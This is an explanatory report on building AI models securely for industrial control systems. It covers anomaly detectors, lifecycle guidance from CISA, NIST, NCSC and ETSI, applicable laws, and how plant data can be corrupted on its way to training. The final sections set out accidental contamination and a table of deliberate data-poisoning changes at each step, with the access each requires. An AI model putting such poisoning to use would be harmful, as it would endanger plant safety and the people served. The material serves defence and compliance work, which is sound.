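# Secure development of AI models for industrial control systems, and the risk of data poisoning

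## What is an industrial control system, and what do AI models do in one?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator stations that run an industrial process, such as water treatment, power generation or car assembly. It is the main kind of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. OT also includes building ventilation and electronic door locks. Machine-learning models, which derive their behaviour from data rather than from rules an engineer wrote, now work alongside these systems to flag abnormal readings, estimate when a machine will fail and, in some research projects, issue commands. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency sees organisations increasingly integrating AI into OT. These models learn from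 plant records, and data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of those records to change what a model learns.

### The control loop and the systems above it

The basic unit of an ICS is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical quantity and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set point, the target engineers have chosen, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, carries out the command and alters the process, which changes the next measurement. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats this cycle continually. One cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

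For example, an invented water plant has one tank, 4 m high with a floor area of 1.5 m². The tank holds 6 m³, and every 1.5 m³ of water raises the level by one metre. Three sensors measure level, inflow and outflow. A pump fills the tank at 6 m³ an hour while customers draw 3 m³ an hour. The PLC starts the pump when the level falls to 2 m and stops it at 3 m. The tank gains 3 m³ an hour while the pump runs, so the level rises one metre in half an hour, and it falls at the same rate when the pump is off.

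Supervisory software collects values from the whole site and sends set points down to the PLC. Operators watch and adjust the process on screens called human-machine interfaces. A database called the historian stores sensor readings and equipment states, and it supplies most of the training data for plant models.

The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in them could not disable it, although NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate. In the invented plant, it is a separate level switch that cuts the pump's power at 3.8 m. If the PLC fails to stop the pump at 3 m, the water reaches that switch 24 minutes later.

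### Where models sit

Engineers commonly sort plant equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from field devices up to the office network. The AI uses in the table below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. The guidance also sets out a secure development lifecycle. The last column of the table shows where the invented plant fits.

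| Purdue level | Equipment | One AI use | In the invented plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data for predictive models | Level and flow sensors, pump |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained model that detects anomalies on the controller itself | PLC, with no model on it |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory software, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator | Anomaly detector on the tank level |
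| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, production management | Prediction of maintenance needs from historian data | Model that predicts pump failure |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and enterprise IT | Language models and agents that improve business workflows | Drafting of maintenance orders |

CISA's table lists established and potential uses together, so it doesn't show how common each one is. In the table, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the process, and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant.

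### Reading, advising and controlling

The effect of a wrong output depends more on where the output goes than on the model's level. If the detector on the tank level only reads data, it stores a score for engineers who later study a disturbance, and a wrong score wastes some of their time. If it advises, it puts an alarm on the operator's screen, and the operator decides whether to stop the pump. If it changes control settings, its output goes to the PLC, which stops the pump without anyone's approval. A single false alarm could then cut off the supply, because customers keep drawing 3 m³ an hour and a tank standing at 2.5 m runs dry in 75 minutes unless somebody restarts the pump.

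Both models in the invented plant are advisory. The detector alerts the operator. The second model estimates whether the pump will fail within the next 30 days, and the maintenance crew decides how to respond. Neither model has a connection that would let it write to the PLC.

CISA advises plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. But human approval is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because relying on automation erodes operators' manual skills and attention, as the same guidance describes. If an operator accepts every recommendation, a model that only advises has as much influence over the process as one that controls it directly.

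Few companies seem to know which of their AI models could affect physical processes. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey in which 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. The figure is a rough indication at best, because Nozomi and the other sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject and the survey focused on AI for OT cybersecurity.

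### How a detector learns what is normal

To train a model, a program feeds it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the error, and repeats the process. Developers divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to set the parameters and the validation data to choose settings such as the alarm threshold. They hold back the test data until the end, then use it to estimate how well the model will perform on new readings.

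Plants produce plenty of records of normal operation, but a full collection of attacks is hard to get, so an anomaly detector usually learns what normal looks like and treats departures from it as suspect. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using 449,919 records from Secure Water Treatment, a six-stage testbed in Singapore. For most of their detectors, they used 70% of the records for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They trained the detectors only on the normal records in the training part, and kept the labelled attacks in the other two parts so they could set thresholds and count misses. One detector works on stretches of 30 consecutive records instead of single ones. For that detector, they kept the records in time order and cut the stretches within each part, so that no stretch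 crossed from one part into another.

The pump model, by contrast, must learn from examples of pumps that failed and pumps that did not, with maintenance records showing which are which. A single pump may fail only once in several years, so a small plant would probably depend on a vendor's data from many sites.

One common kind of anomaly detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Ogunsusi (2023), in *From Patterns to Threats*, describes one that narrows 38 measurements to 24, then 12, then 6 numbers, and widens them again through 12 and 24 back to 38. Six numbers cannot carry 38 unrelated values. Training on normal data therefore pushes the network to exploit the regularities of normal operation, and readings that obey those regularities come back almost unchanged. Readings that break them tend to come back wrong. The anomaly score is the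 average squared gap between the n original values x and their reconstructions x̂:

score = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The main pattern in the tank's data is that the two flows determine how the level changes. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 2.5 m while the pump is running. After 20 minutes the flows have added 1 m³, and the water is 0.67 m higher than the screen shows. Each reading is still in its usual range, so an alarm with fixed limits on each sensor would not go off. An autoencoder trained on half-hour stretches of all three signals should reconstruct a rising level from those flows, and the gap between that and the flat sensor reading raises the score. The PLC never receives the value that would make it stop the pump, so the operator has 39 minutes after the sensor sticks before the safety switch trips.

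How large must the gap be before an alarm sounds? Developers answer this in several ways:

- *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) takes the average score on healthy training data and adds a multiple of the standard deviation, for example 2.5.
- *PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector for the same water-treatment testbed, uses the 99th percentile of the validation scores. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-SignalConsistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) also takes a high percentile, from normal validation data alone, and treats the choice of percentile as the setting for tolerated false alarms.
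- Ogunsusi and Ozbek and colleagues instead look for the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error on labelled validation data, which requires examples of attacks.

The model can raise a false alarm by flagging normal operation, or it can miss a real fault. Raising the threshold makes false alarms less common but missed faults more likely. If the tank's detector scores one stretch of readings a minute and the threshold is the 99th percentile of normal scores, about 14 normal stretches a day will exceed it, or some 430 a month. Many of these will overlap and look like one episode to the operator. But with only one real fault a month, nearly every alarm is still false, which is why CISA wants owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile would cut the daily number to one or two, but a stuck sensor would then have to produce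 a larger gap to trigger an alarm, so it would take longer to detect.

*Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (2026) covers a related task, detecting worn drills by their sound. The autoencoder caught all 17 worn drills, but it also flagged 8 of them while they were still healthy. The developers deliberately set a cautious threshold and regard such warnings as acceptable because each one prompts only an inspection. That reasoning suits maintenance, where a crew can look at a drill when it has time, but it works poorly in a control room, where false alarms distract the operator from real ones.

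The network's parameters and threshold both come from records that someone has declared normal. If those records are wrong, or if the plant changes after training (drift), the model's baseline for normal operation will be wrong.

### Language models and agents

The tank's two models are predictive, meaning they take sensor values and output a score. A large language model (LLM) takes a request in ordinary language and generates text, usually with some built-in randomness, so the same request can get different answers. It can also produce plausible but false statements. An agent is software that uses LLMs or other models to make decisions and act on them without waiting for a person. CISA says LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

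Unreliability is only part of the reason, because a better model cannot make up for missing input. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of a command to open the inlet valve of an invented mixing tank, which is safe when the tank is 50% full and unsafe at 96%. A model that receives only the command gets the same input in both cases, so it cannot reliably answer both correctly. The researchers built 15 such pairs and tested four language models on them. Without the state of the machine, none could reliably tell the paired cases apart, even when given the safety rules. With the state added, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst got none. A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15, but the same rules had defined the correct answers, so this confirms only that the information was sufficient.

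The four models are small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the team wrote the commands and most of the rules itself. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would perform. The point about missing information follows from logic, so it applies to those systems too.

Researchers are connecting language models to machines. Taukoor and colleagues cite a project by Hofmann and colleagues in which an LLM changes values on a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the model and the controller. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), one component turns raw PLC signals into descriptions of events, and agents respond with control commands. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), agents propose a recovery plan after a fault, and fixed checks compare the plan with the plant's interlocks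 (rules that block unsafe actions), operating limits and physics before it takes effect. According to the paper, the abilities LLMs showed in earlier work do not yet amount to fault handling that could be deployed in safety-critical plants.

AI agents are rarely used in production, even for the less risky task of defending OT networks, where 5.0% of respondents to the Nozomi Networks survey had them in production. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of five countries recommend that organisations introduce agents in small steps and keep them under human oversight.

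### Why errors cost more here than in an office

A software mistake in a plant can move water, heat or machinery, while one in an office can usually be fixed by correcting a document or restarting a program. NIST puts human safety first among its priorities for operational technology (OT), followed by protection of the process. A control loop may also need every answer within a fixed interval, whereas an office user can tolerate a delay of a few seconds. Such a loop can't rely on a model whose response time varies with a distant server.

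Industrial control systems are slow to repair. Operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and rebooting a component in mid-process may not be possible. Both the vendor and the plant must test a software update before anyone installs it, and the system may need revalidation afterwards. NIST puts the life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office equipment. A new AI model may therefore have to work with a controller that lacks encryption, error logs or the memory to add them, and a flaw that an office would patch overnight can remain in a plant until the next planned shutdown. NIST's guide came out two years before the agencies' AI guidance, and NIST has proposed new or expanded material on AI and machine learning for the next edition.

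Functional safety and cybersecurity overlap in industrial control systems, and the terms are easy to confuse. Functional safety depends on the correct operation of equipment that protects people, property and the environment from physical harm, whatever the cause. Cybersecurity protects information and systems against unauthorised access, alteration or disruption. For example, a worn pump seal that floods the tank room is a safety problem even when no attacker is involved, while the theft of a historian export is a security problem that causes no immediate physical harm.

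An intruder who alters the level reading causes both problems at once. Something similar has happened without AI. Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems* relays a CISA warning that attackers had tampered with PLC project files and the data on operators' displays in several US infrastructure sectors, disrupting operations and costing the victims money.

Safety and security can also conflict, and NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. For example, a screen that locks after three wrong passwords keeps an intruder from operating the tank's pump, but it can also lock out a hurried operator who has 24 minutes to stop the pump.

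## What is a secure development lifecycle for AI, and who requires it?

A secure development lifecycle spreads security work over the whole life of a product, from design to retirement, instead of leaving it to one inspection before release. Suppliers of industrial equipment had such a lifecycle before they sold AI. Their main standard is IEC 62443-4-1, published in 2018 as part of IEC 62443, an international series on the security of industrial automation. It has requirements in eight areas: security management, security requirements, design, implementation, testing, the handling of reported flaws, updates, and instructions for users. Suppose a researcher finds that the PLC in the invented water plant obeys commands without checking who sent them. Under the standard, the supplier needs a working procedure for receiving the report, judging the danger, testing a fix and telling customers.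 Auditors examine such procedures when they certify a supplier. The certificate is evidence of how the supplier works, but a particular PLC from that supplier can still have flaws.

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* applies to all kinds of software. Its practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing software with few vulnerabilities, and responding to those that remain. NIST presents them as a starting point that each organisation adapts to its own risks.

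Version 1.1 of NIST's framework is the established edition. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) proposed a revision in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to publish the final text by 31 March, but its framework page, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as final. The draft adds a practice that would help plants by asking suppliers to test their updates and preferably let customers control them.

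### What a trained model adds

An engineer can find the line in the PLC's program that stops the pump at 3 m. The tank's anomaly detector has no such line, because its parameters are learned from the historian's records. Training the same code separately on February's and March's records produces two different detectors, but a reviewer reading the code would see no difference between them. If the level sensor was stuck for part of March, the second detector may treat a flat reading as normal.

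*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's framework to AI models, and many of its additions concern data. Developers should check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it for training or testing, which is a high-priority task. They should also verify the data's provenance (where it came from and who changed it) and record when it is unknown. They should store a model's parameters apart from its training data, so that an intruder who reaches the historian export can't also replace the finished model. They should retest the model after each retraining and whenever they add a data source, and set criteria for when to stop using it or return to an earlier version.

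Booth and colleagues concede that developers cannot track every step of collection, processing and training, and ask them to document the parts that secure practices don't cover. This is sensible advice for a plant, where records may predate all the current staff.

The supplement also covers less than its list of tasks suggests. It addresses generative AI and dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models with potential for serious misuse. The tank's small autoencoder is neither, although the supplement's data practices suit it well. The supplement excludes deployment, operation and most of data management. A plant that followed it alone would check historian records when training a model, but would get little help deciding who may edit the historian in the years before. NIST wrote the supplement under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but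 still offered it as a final publication in April 2026. Companies outside government can use it voluntarily.

### The four stages and their documents

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 covers the stages that the NIST supplement omits. It divides the lifecycle into design, procurement or development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. These stages come from *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA issued in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. The 2023 guidelines call the second stage "development" because they are written for providers, the organisations that develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service. CISA added procurement because it was writing for plant owners, who may never build a model.

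CISA describes each stage in a sentence or two. The NCSC guidelines are more specific about records, so they show more clearly which document a team should be able to produce at each stage.

At the design stage, the owner decides whether to use AI at all. CISA wants owners to check first whether an established method would meet the need, and NSA (2025) summarizes this as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. For the stuck level sensor, an established method is a short program that compares the expected rise in level while the pump runs, 2 m an hour, with the measured rise over the past half hour. If the program raised an alarm at a difference of 0.3 m, it would react nine minutes after the sensor stuck. It has no training data to poison, though false flow readings could still mislead it. The learned detector is worth having only if it finds faults that this program misses,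 such as an unusual pattern of pump starts.

This stage produces a use-case assessment with a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, how they could do it and what would happen. CISA gives a fictional example for a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It defines success as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and its security requirements include logging all access to the collected data. The only risk it lists is that the owner might replace equipment too early. But a saboteur would probably prefer that the model miss a failing generator, so a team that copies the example should add that risk.

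Whether it buys or builds the model, the team needs a data card and a model card, which are short descriptions of a dataset and a model. NCSC wants such documentation to include the sources of the training data and the model's intended scope, limitations, likely failure modes and suggested review frequency. The tank's data card would state which weeks of historian data went into training, who declared them normal and when someone last calibrated the sensors. A buyer should be able to get equivalent cards from the vendor.

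NCSC also wants developers to share cryptographic hashes of models and datasets. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. Checking the hash can show whether anyone has altered the March records since the developer computed it, but it can't detect earlier tampering, because the developer would have computed the hash from the poisoned file.

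CISA expects owners to test the model on separate equipment before they move it into production. At deployment, the team should have a test report that includes the hash of the version it tested, so that nobody can install another version under the same approval. The team should keep the report with an incident plan that explains how operators run the plant without the model. For the tank, this plan can be short because the PLC controls the pump whether or not the detector is working.

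During operation and maintenance, the main document is a change record that links every model version to its training data, its test results and the person who approved it. The team also logs the model's inputs and outputs. CISA recommends this for oversight, and NCSC recommends it for investigating a compromise. If the detector misses an overflow, engineers can work out which version was running and which records it was trained on. NCSC advises treating logs as sensitive data and protecting their integrity, because an intruder who can edit them can hide the cause of a failure.

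### Who does what

CISA tells plant owners to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator (the firm that connects the parts into a working system), but doesn't allocate the tasks. NCSC gives providers more of the responsibility, reasoning that users usually can't see enough of a system to judge its risks. The two positions are compatible if each task goes to the party with the knowledge to do it. Booth and colleagues suggest a contract that names the party responsible for each practice and how that party will prove it did the work.

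The table shows one division that follows this logic. The fallback in its last row is the conventional automation or manual operation the plant returns to when it switches the model off.

| Task | Model bought | Model built in-house | Existing model customised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the training data | Model developer | Plant owner | Developer checks its original data, owner checks the plant's records |
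| Confirm that the model suits the control equipment | Equipment supplier | Equipment supplier, at the owner's request | Equipment supplier |
| Connect the model to the plant | Integrator, under the owner's network rules | Owner or integrator | Integrator, under the owner's network rules |
| Test it on the plant's own readings | Owner, after seeing the developer's results | Owner's staff who did not build it | Owner, after the developer has retested the adapted model |
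| Approve new versions and maintain the fallback | Owner | Owner | Owner |

In-house development gives the owner complete control over the design, as CISA points out, but it also makes the owner responsible for nearly every task in the table. NIST's framework calls for a design review by someone not involved in the design, and a plant with a staff of three may not have such a person. Small plants will therefore usually have to buy a model or hire outside reviewers.

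Customising a model creates the most room for dispute over who is responsible for a failure. Suppose a vendor trains the pump-failure model on data from many sites, and an integrator then adjusts it with the example plant's maintenance records. When the model misses a worn bearing, the vendor can blame those records, while the owner can blame the original model. If each party keeps a hash and test results for whatever it handed over, they can repeat the tests at each step and find where performance dropped.

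### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's January 2025 *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI* extends the lifecycle to five phases by adding secure end of life. techUK's *Government responds to call for views* lists the code's five stakeholder groups as developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and affected entities. The data custodian, who controls access to data and is responsible for its integrity, is the useful addition for data poisoning. In the invented plant, this is whoever administers the historian. That person can change what the anomaly detector learns and may not know the detector exists.

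ETSI, a European standards body, then turned the code into a standard. According to Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*, the voluntary code was to serve as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI adopted its successor, EN 304 223 version 2.1.1, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. CISA published its guidance five days before ETSI adopted the new standard and refers readers to the older specification, so owners who follow that reference should look for the newer text.

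ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles, from raising awareness of threats to disposing of data and models. It applies to deep neural networks as well as generative AI, so it fits a tank detector better than the NIST supplement does. It does not cover academics who build systems purely for research. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

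Disposal matters in a plant because, according to CISA's advice on data, a model trained on flow and pressure readings may retain traces of them for years, even though the readings themselves lose most of their value quickly. An old copy of the model could still reveal when a factory runs or how much it produces, even after the historian export is deleted.

ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack that introduces malicious data into a training set. CISA also uses the term for accidents, warning of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". The difference matters to owners because a security team may investigate an attack while nobody takes responsibility for a miscalibrated sensor. The accidental kind is better called contamination, which covers any wrong or mislabelled training data, whatever the cause.

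These documents agree on most points, but much of that agreement comes from one source, the NCSC guidelines of 2023. DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* states that the UK department based its code on those guidelines. The ETSI standard grew out of the code, and CISA took its four stages from the guidelines. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the documents had been written independently, and the guidelines' recommendations rest more on expert judgement than on measured results in plants.

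### Standards written mainly for IT

CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards broadly align with deploying AI in IT environments, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. It still recommends the ETSI documents, but wants owners to judge how far those documents apply to OT.

Software updates show the problem. NCSC tells providers to include automated updates by default in every product. In an office, this closes security holes quickly. In the invented plant, an automatic update could replace the tank's detector overnight with a version that nobody has tested on the tank's readings. The morning shift would see the same screen and have no reason to suspect that the alarm threshold had changed. NCSC recognises that a changed model can behave differently, and wants providers to treat major updates as new versions and let users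 preview them. NIST's draft preference for customer control suits a plant better, but the owner must then test and install security fixes on time.

IT standards also tend to be written for systems that their operators can inspect. At a plant, the data may pass through a sensor, a PLC, a historian and an export program, each from a different supplier, before a developer sees it. CISA lists proprietary protocols and formats among the obstacles to combining such data. A general instruction to verify provenance gives the owner no method for doing so when one of those suppliers has gone out of business.

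### Does IEC 62443 already cover the risk?

Some people in industry think that plants need little beyond the security standards they already have. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), said in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a company following the IEC 62443 series "should have little risk from embedded AI". The series groups equipment with similar security needs into zones, and the owner decides which connections, called conduits, to allow between them. Reynolds argues that the network will block an embedded model from communicating outside its zone unless the owner permits it.

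The argument works well for unwanted connections. CISA observes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need internet access. If the maker of the tank's PLC added a model that sent readings to a distant server, a properly configured zone would block the transmission even if the owner didn't know the model existed. This is an advantage when suppliers add features without much explanation.

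Poisoned data can travel over connections that the owner has deliberately allowed. The level sensor has to send readings to the PLC, the PLC has to pass them to the historian, and someone has to export the historian's records for training. Suppose a contractor with a valid account changes a month of level readings before the export. Each transfer still uses an allowed connection between allowed machines. A firewall can check the sender, destination and message type, but it can't detect that the water stood at 3.1 m when the record shows 2.5 m.

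One-way connections have the same gap. CISA recommends pushing data out of the OT network so that an AI system has no standing access to that network. This protects the pump from a compromised AI server, but it doesn't stop false readings from reaching the AI system. If the vendor trained the pump-failure model on records from 50 other sites, no zone in this plant could have protected those records.

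Reynolds could reply that the IEC 62443 series covers much more than zones, including user authentication, access rights and system integrity, and that IEC 62443-4-1 requires suppliers to manage the security of their own development. If a plant applied all of this, fewer people could edit its historian and the plant would have a better chance of finding out who did, which would lower the risk of poisoning. The series protects less against an authorised person who alters the data, an honest labelling mistake, or data corrupted at a vendor's other customers. The 2018 edition of IEC 62443-4-1 has no requirement specific to training data.

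Other suppliers in the same article take positions between the two. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes control equipment, thinks AI doesn't fundamentally change how companies should manage cybersecurity. His colleague Lauren Blocker recommends watching for unexpected changes to configurations and process variables, even when they come from authenticated accounts. This could catch the contractor if the monitoring covers stored records as well as live equipment. Sean Tufts of Claroty, an OT security company, wants owners to validate third-party models before deployment. All of these speakers have products or services to sell, and ISA, which Reynolds once led, publishes the standards he recommends.

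Food Engineering also cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. This figure can't show that access controls would have prevented the breaches unless we also know how many of the unaffected organisations lacked them. The study supports Reynolds's general emphasis on access, but the breaches occurred in business systems, so it doesn't measure how often anyone poisons plant data.

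### Voluntary guidance and binding law

On their own, the guidance and standards above do not bind private plants. A buyer can make them binding through a contract, for example by accepting only PLCs from suppliers certified under IEC 62443-4-1, and a law can cite a standard as a way to comply. The laws in the next table apply without a contract, but each covers only certain organisations or products.

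| Law | Who must comply | Relevance to a plant model | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Names data poisoning explicitly | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Secure development, data integrity, vulnerability handling | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
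| EU Machinery Regulation | Mainly makers of machinery and safety components | Safety functions that use machine learning | 20 January 2027 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large operators in listed sectors, including drinking water | Security of suppliers, purchasing and development | National rules due by October 2024 |
| US reliability standards for the power grid | Owners and operators of the bulk electric system | Supplier risk and control of software changes | In force |
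| America's Water Infrastructure Act | Community water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Risk assessment that includes automated systems | Every five years; latest deadline for the smallest group 30 June 2026 |

The AI Act deals with poisoning most directly. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. The article does not specify how much poisoned data a model must tolerate or prescribe a test, so developers will depend on technical standards for the details. Its wording also does not clearly cover a contractor with a valid account, although the data quality rules in Article 10 apply whatever the cause of an error.

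Whether the tank's detector is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A vendor would therefore probably have to comply with Article 15 if it sold the autoencoder to prevent overflows, but not if it sold it only to detect intruders. The pump-failure model is less likely to be high-risk, because the maintenance crew uses it to schedule work.

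The Act also affects the choice between buying and building a system. An owner who buys a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. An owner who builds one and puts it into service takes on the much longer list of duties for providers. An owner or integrator who substantially modifies a system bought from someone else can also take on those duties.

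Companies have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. Its high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved both dates to those in the table, so Article 15 does not yet impose any duty on vendors of plant models.

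The Cyber Resilience Act will have a wider effect because it covers most connected products, with or without AI. Makers must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also design new products to protect stored and transmitted data against unauthorised changes. A data historian sold after that date must meet this requirement, which may do more against poisoning than any rule about models. The Act's preamble exempts products for industrial environments from automatic updates where these could interfere with operations, which avoids the conflict in the NCSC guidelines. The Act doesn't cover a detector that a plant builds for its own use, because the plant doesn't place it on the market.

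The Machinery Regulation is narrower, requiring makers to have an independent body assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving" through machine learning. This clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but it is debatable whether it covers one whose parameters the maker froze before sale. The requirement doesn't affect the invented plant because its safety system is a simple level switch.

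The United States has no comparable law on poisoning in industrial AI. Its rules for the power grid require utilities to manage supplier risks and control changes to covered systems. These rules could apply to the software that runs a model, but they do not specifically require utilities to examine its training data. The water law requires an assessment of electronic and automated systems but does not mention training data. The invented plant supplies 72 m³ a day, enough for about 360 people at 200 litres each, so it would fall well below the law's threshold of 3,300 people. For such a plant in the United States, the joint guidance of 2025 remains advice.

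Newer US documents may call AI "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The term covers the same technologies that federal law already defines as AI, so a future notice about super intelligence in water plants could concern a detector as small as the one on the tank.

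## How does plant data become training data, and where can it be corrupted?

Plant data can be corrupted at any step between the sensor and the developer. Ozbek and colleagues list historian exports, archived sensor traces, engineering workstations, alarm logs, operators' notes and automated data-cleaning programs among the sources of a training set. One reading from the invented water plant shows how corruption can happen. At 10:00, the pump is running and the water in the tank is at 2.50 m.

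### From the tank to the historian

The level sensor converts the height of the water into an electrical current. Many industrial sensors use a range of 4 to 20 milliamps (mA), so a sensor built for 0 to 4 m sends 14 mA at 2.50 m. Miscalibration is an ordinary fault at this step. If dirt makes the sensor read 0.1 m too high, every record is wrong by the same amount and the curve keeps its normal shape.

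The PLC converts the current back into metres, using a scale that an engineer entered. Suppose a technician fits a replacement sensor built for 0 to 5 m and nobody updates the scale. The new sensor sends 12 mA at 2.50 m, which the PLC converts to 2.00 m. The pump keeps running until the water is actually at 3.75 m, only 5 cm below the safety switch.

Next, the value crosses the plant network to the supervisory software. When a message is lost, some software repeats the last value it received, so a few minutes of lost messages look like a constant level.

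The historian may then discard the reading to save space. A common compression method, the swinging-door algorithm, keeps the points where a trend turns and drops those that lie close to a straight line between them. The tank's level rises and falls in straight lines, so an hour of one-minute readings can shrink to two or three stored points. If a sensor sticks for two minutes while the pump runs, its reading falls 7 cm behind the actual water level. With a tolerance of 8 cm (2% of the sensor's range), the stored data won't show the fault.

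*The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, 2025) measured such losses on simulated signals. Compression understated the standard deviation by 8%, and overly aggressive compression hid 35% of brief anomalies. The right tolerance depends on the signal. With settings chosen for each signal, the algorithm kept 32 of 1,000 temperature points and 331 of 1,000 vibration points.

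Linear regression made smaller errors on the compressed temperature signal than on the original, while a neural network designed for sequences made larger ones. The smaller errors are weak evidence in favour of compression, because a smoothed signal is easier to predict whether or not the model has learned anything about the plant. A detector trained on compressed records could also raise false alarms on live readings, which contain ordinary fluctuations that the historian removed from the training records.

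### From the historian to the training file

An export program joins the level and flow readings by their timestamps. If the flow meters' clock is ten minutes behind, a third of the joined records show the tank filling while its level falls, or the reverse. A one-hour error after a seasonal clock change is harder to see because the pump starts once an hour, so the shifted readings line up with the next cycle.

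A cleaning program then converts units, removes impossible values and fills gaps. Ozbek and colleagues dropped invalid rows and seven measurements that never changed. Dropping those measurements was harmless in their dataset because they stayed constant during attacks too. But if a plant has recorded only normal operation, its engineers can't tell from the data whether a constant measurement would change during an attack. The signal from the tank's safety switch, for example, would stay constant until the switch tripped, so a cleaning program might drop it.

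Someone must also label which periods were normal. Ozbek and colleagues describe how attack records can enter an archive of normal data through missing labels, misaligned event times or careless merging of exports. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 11:20 and the maintenance log shows a repair at 14:00. If the developer excludes only the repair, the 160 minutes of false readings before it go into the training data as normal. An intrusion that staff discover late would cause the same mistake.

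Finally, the developer writes the training file and sets aside the validation and test data. Merging two overlapping exports at this point can count a day twice and give it extra weight. Because the split happens this late, a fault from an earlier step can end up in all three parts. The tank's detector could then score well on test records that contain the same mistake as its training records. Ozbek and colleagues kept their validation and test data clean to isolate the effect of bad training data, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate failures in real pipelines.

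### Deliberate changes and the access they need

An attacker could imitate most of these faults. The table lists a deliberate change at each step and the access it would require.

| Step | Deliberate change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Altering the calibration | Physical access or the sensor's configuration tool |
| PLC | Changing the scale or a stored value | An engineering workstation or a network path to a poorly protected PLC |
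| Network | Altering a message in transit | A device on the control network |
| Historian | Editing old records or loosening the compression | An administrator's account |
| Export and cleaning | Making the program shift or omit records | Permission to edit the program |
| Labelling | Marking a disturbance as normal | Permission to edit the labels or the maintenance log |
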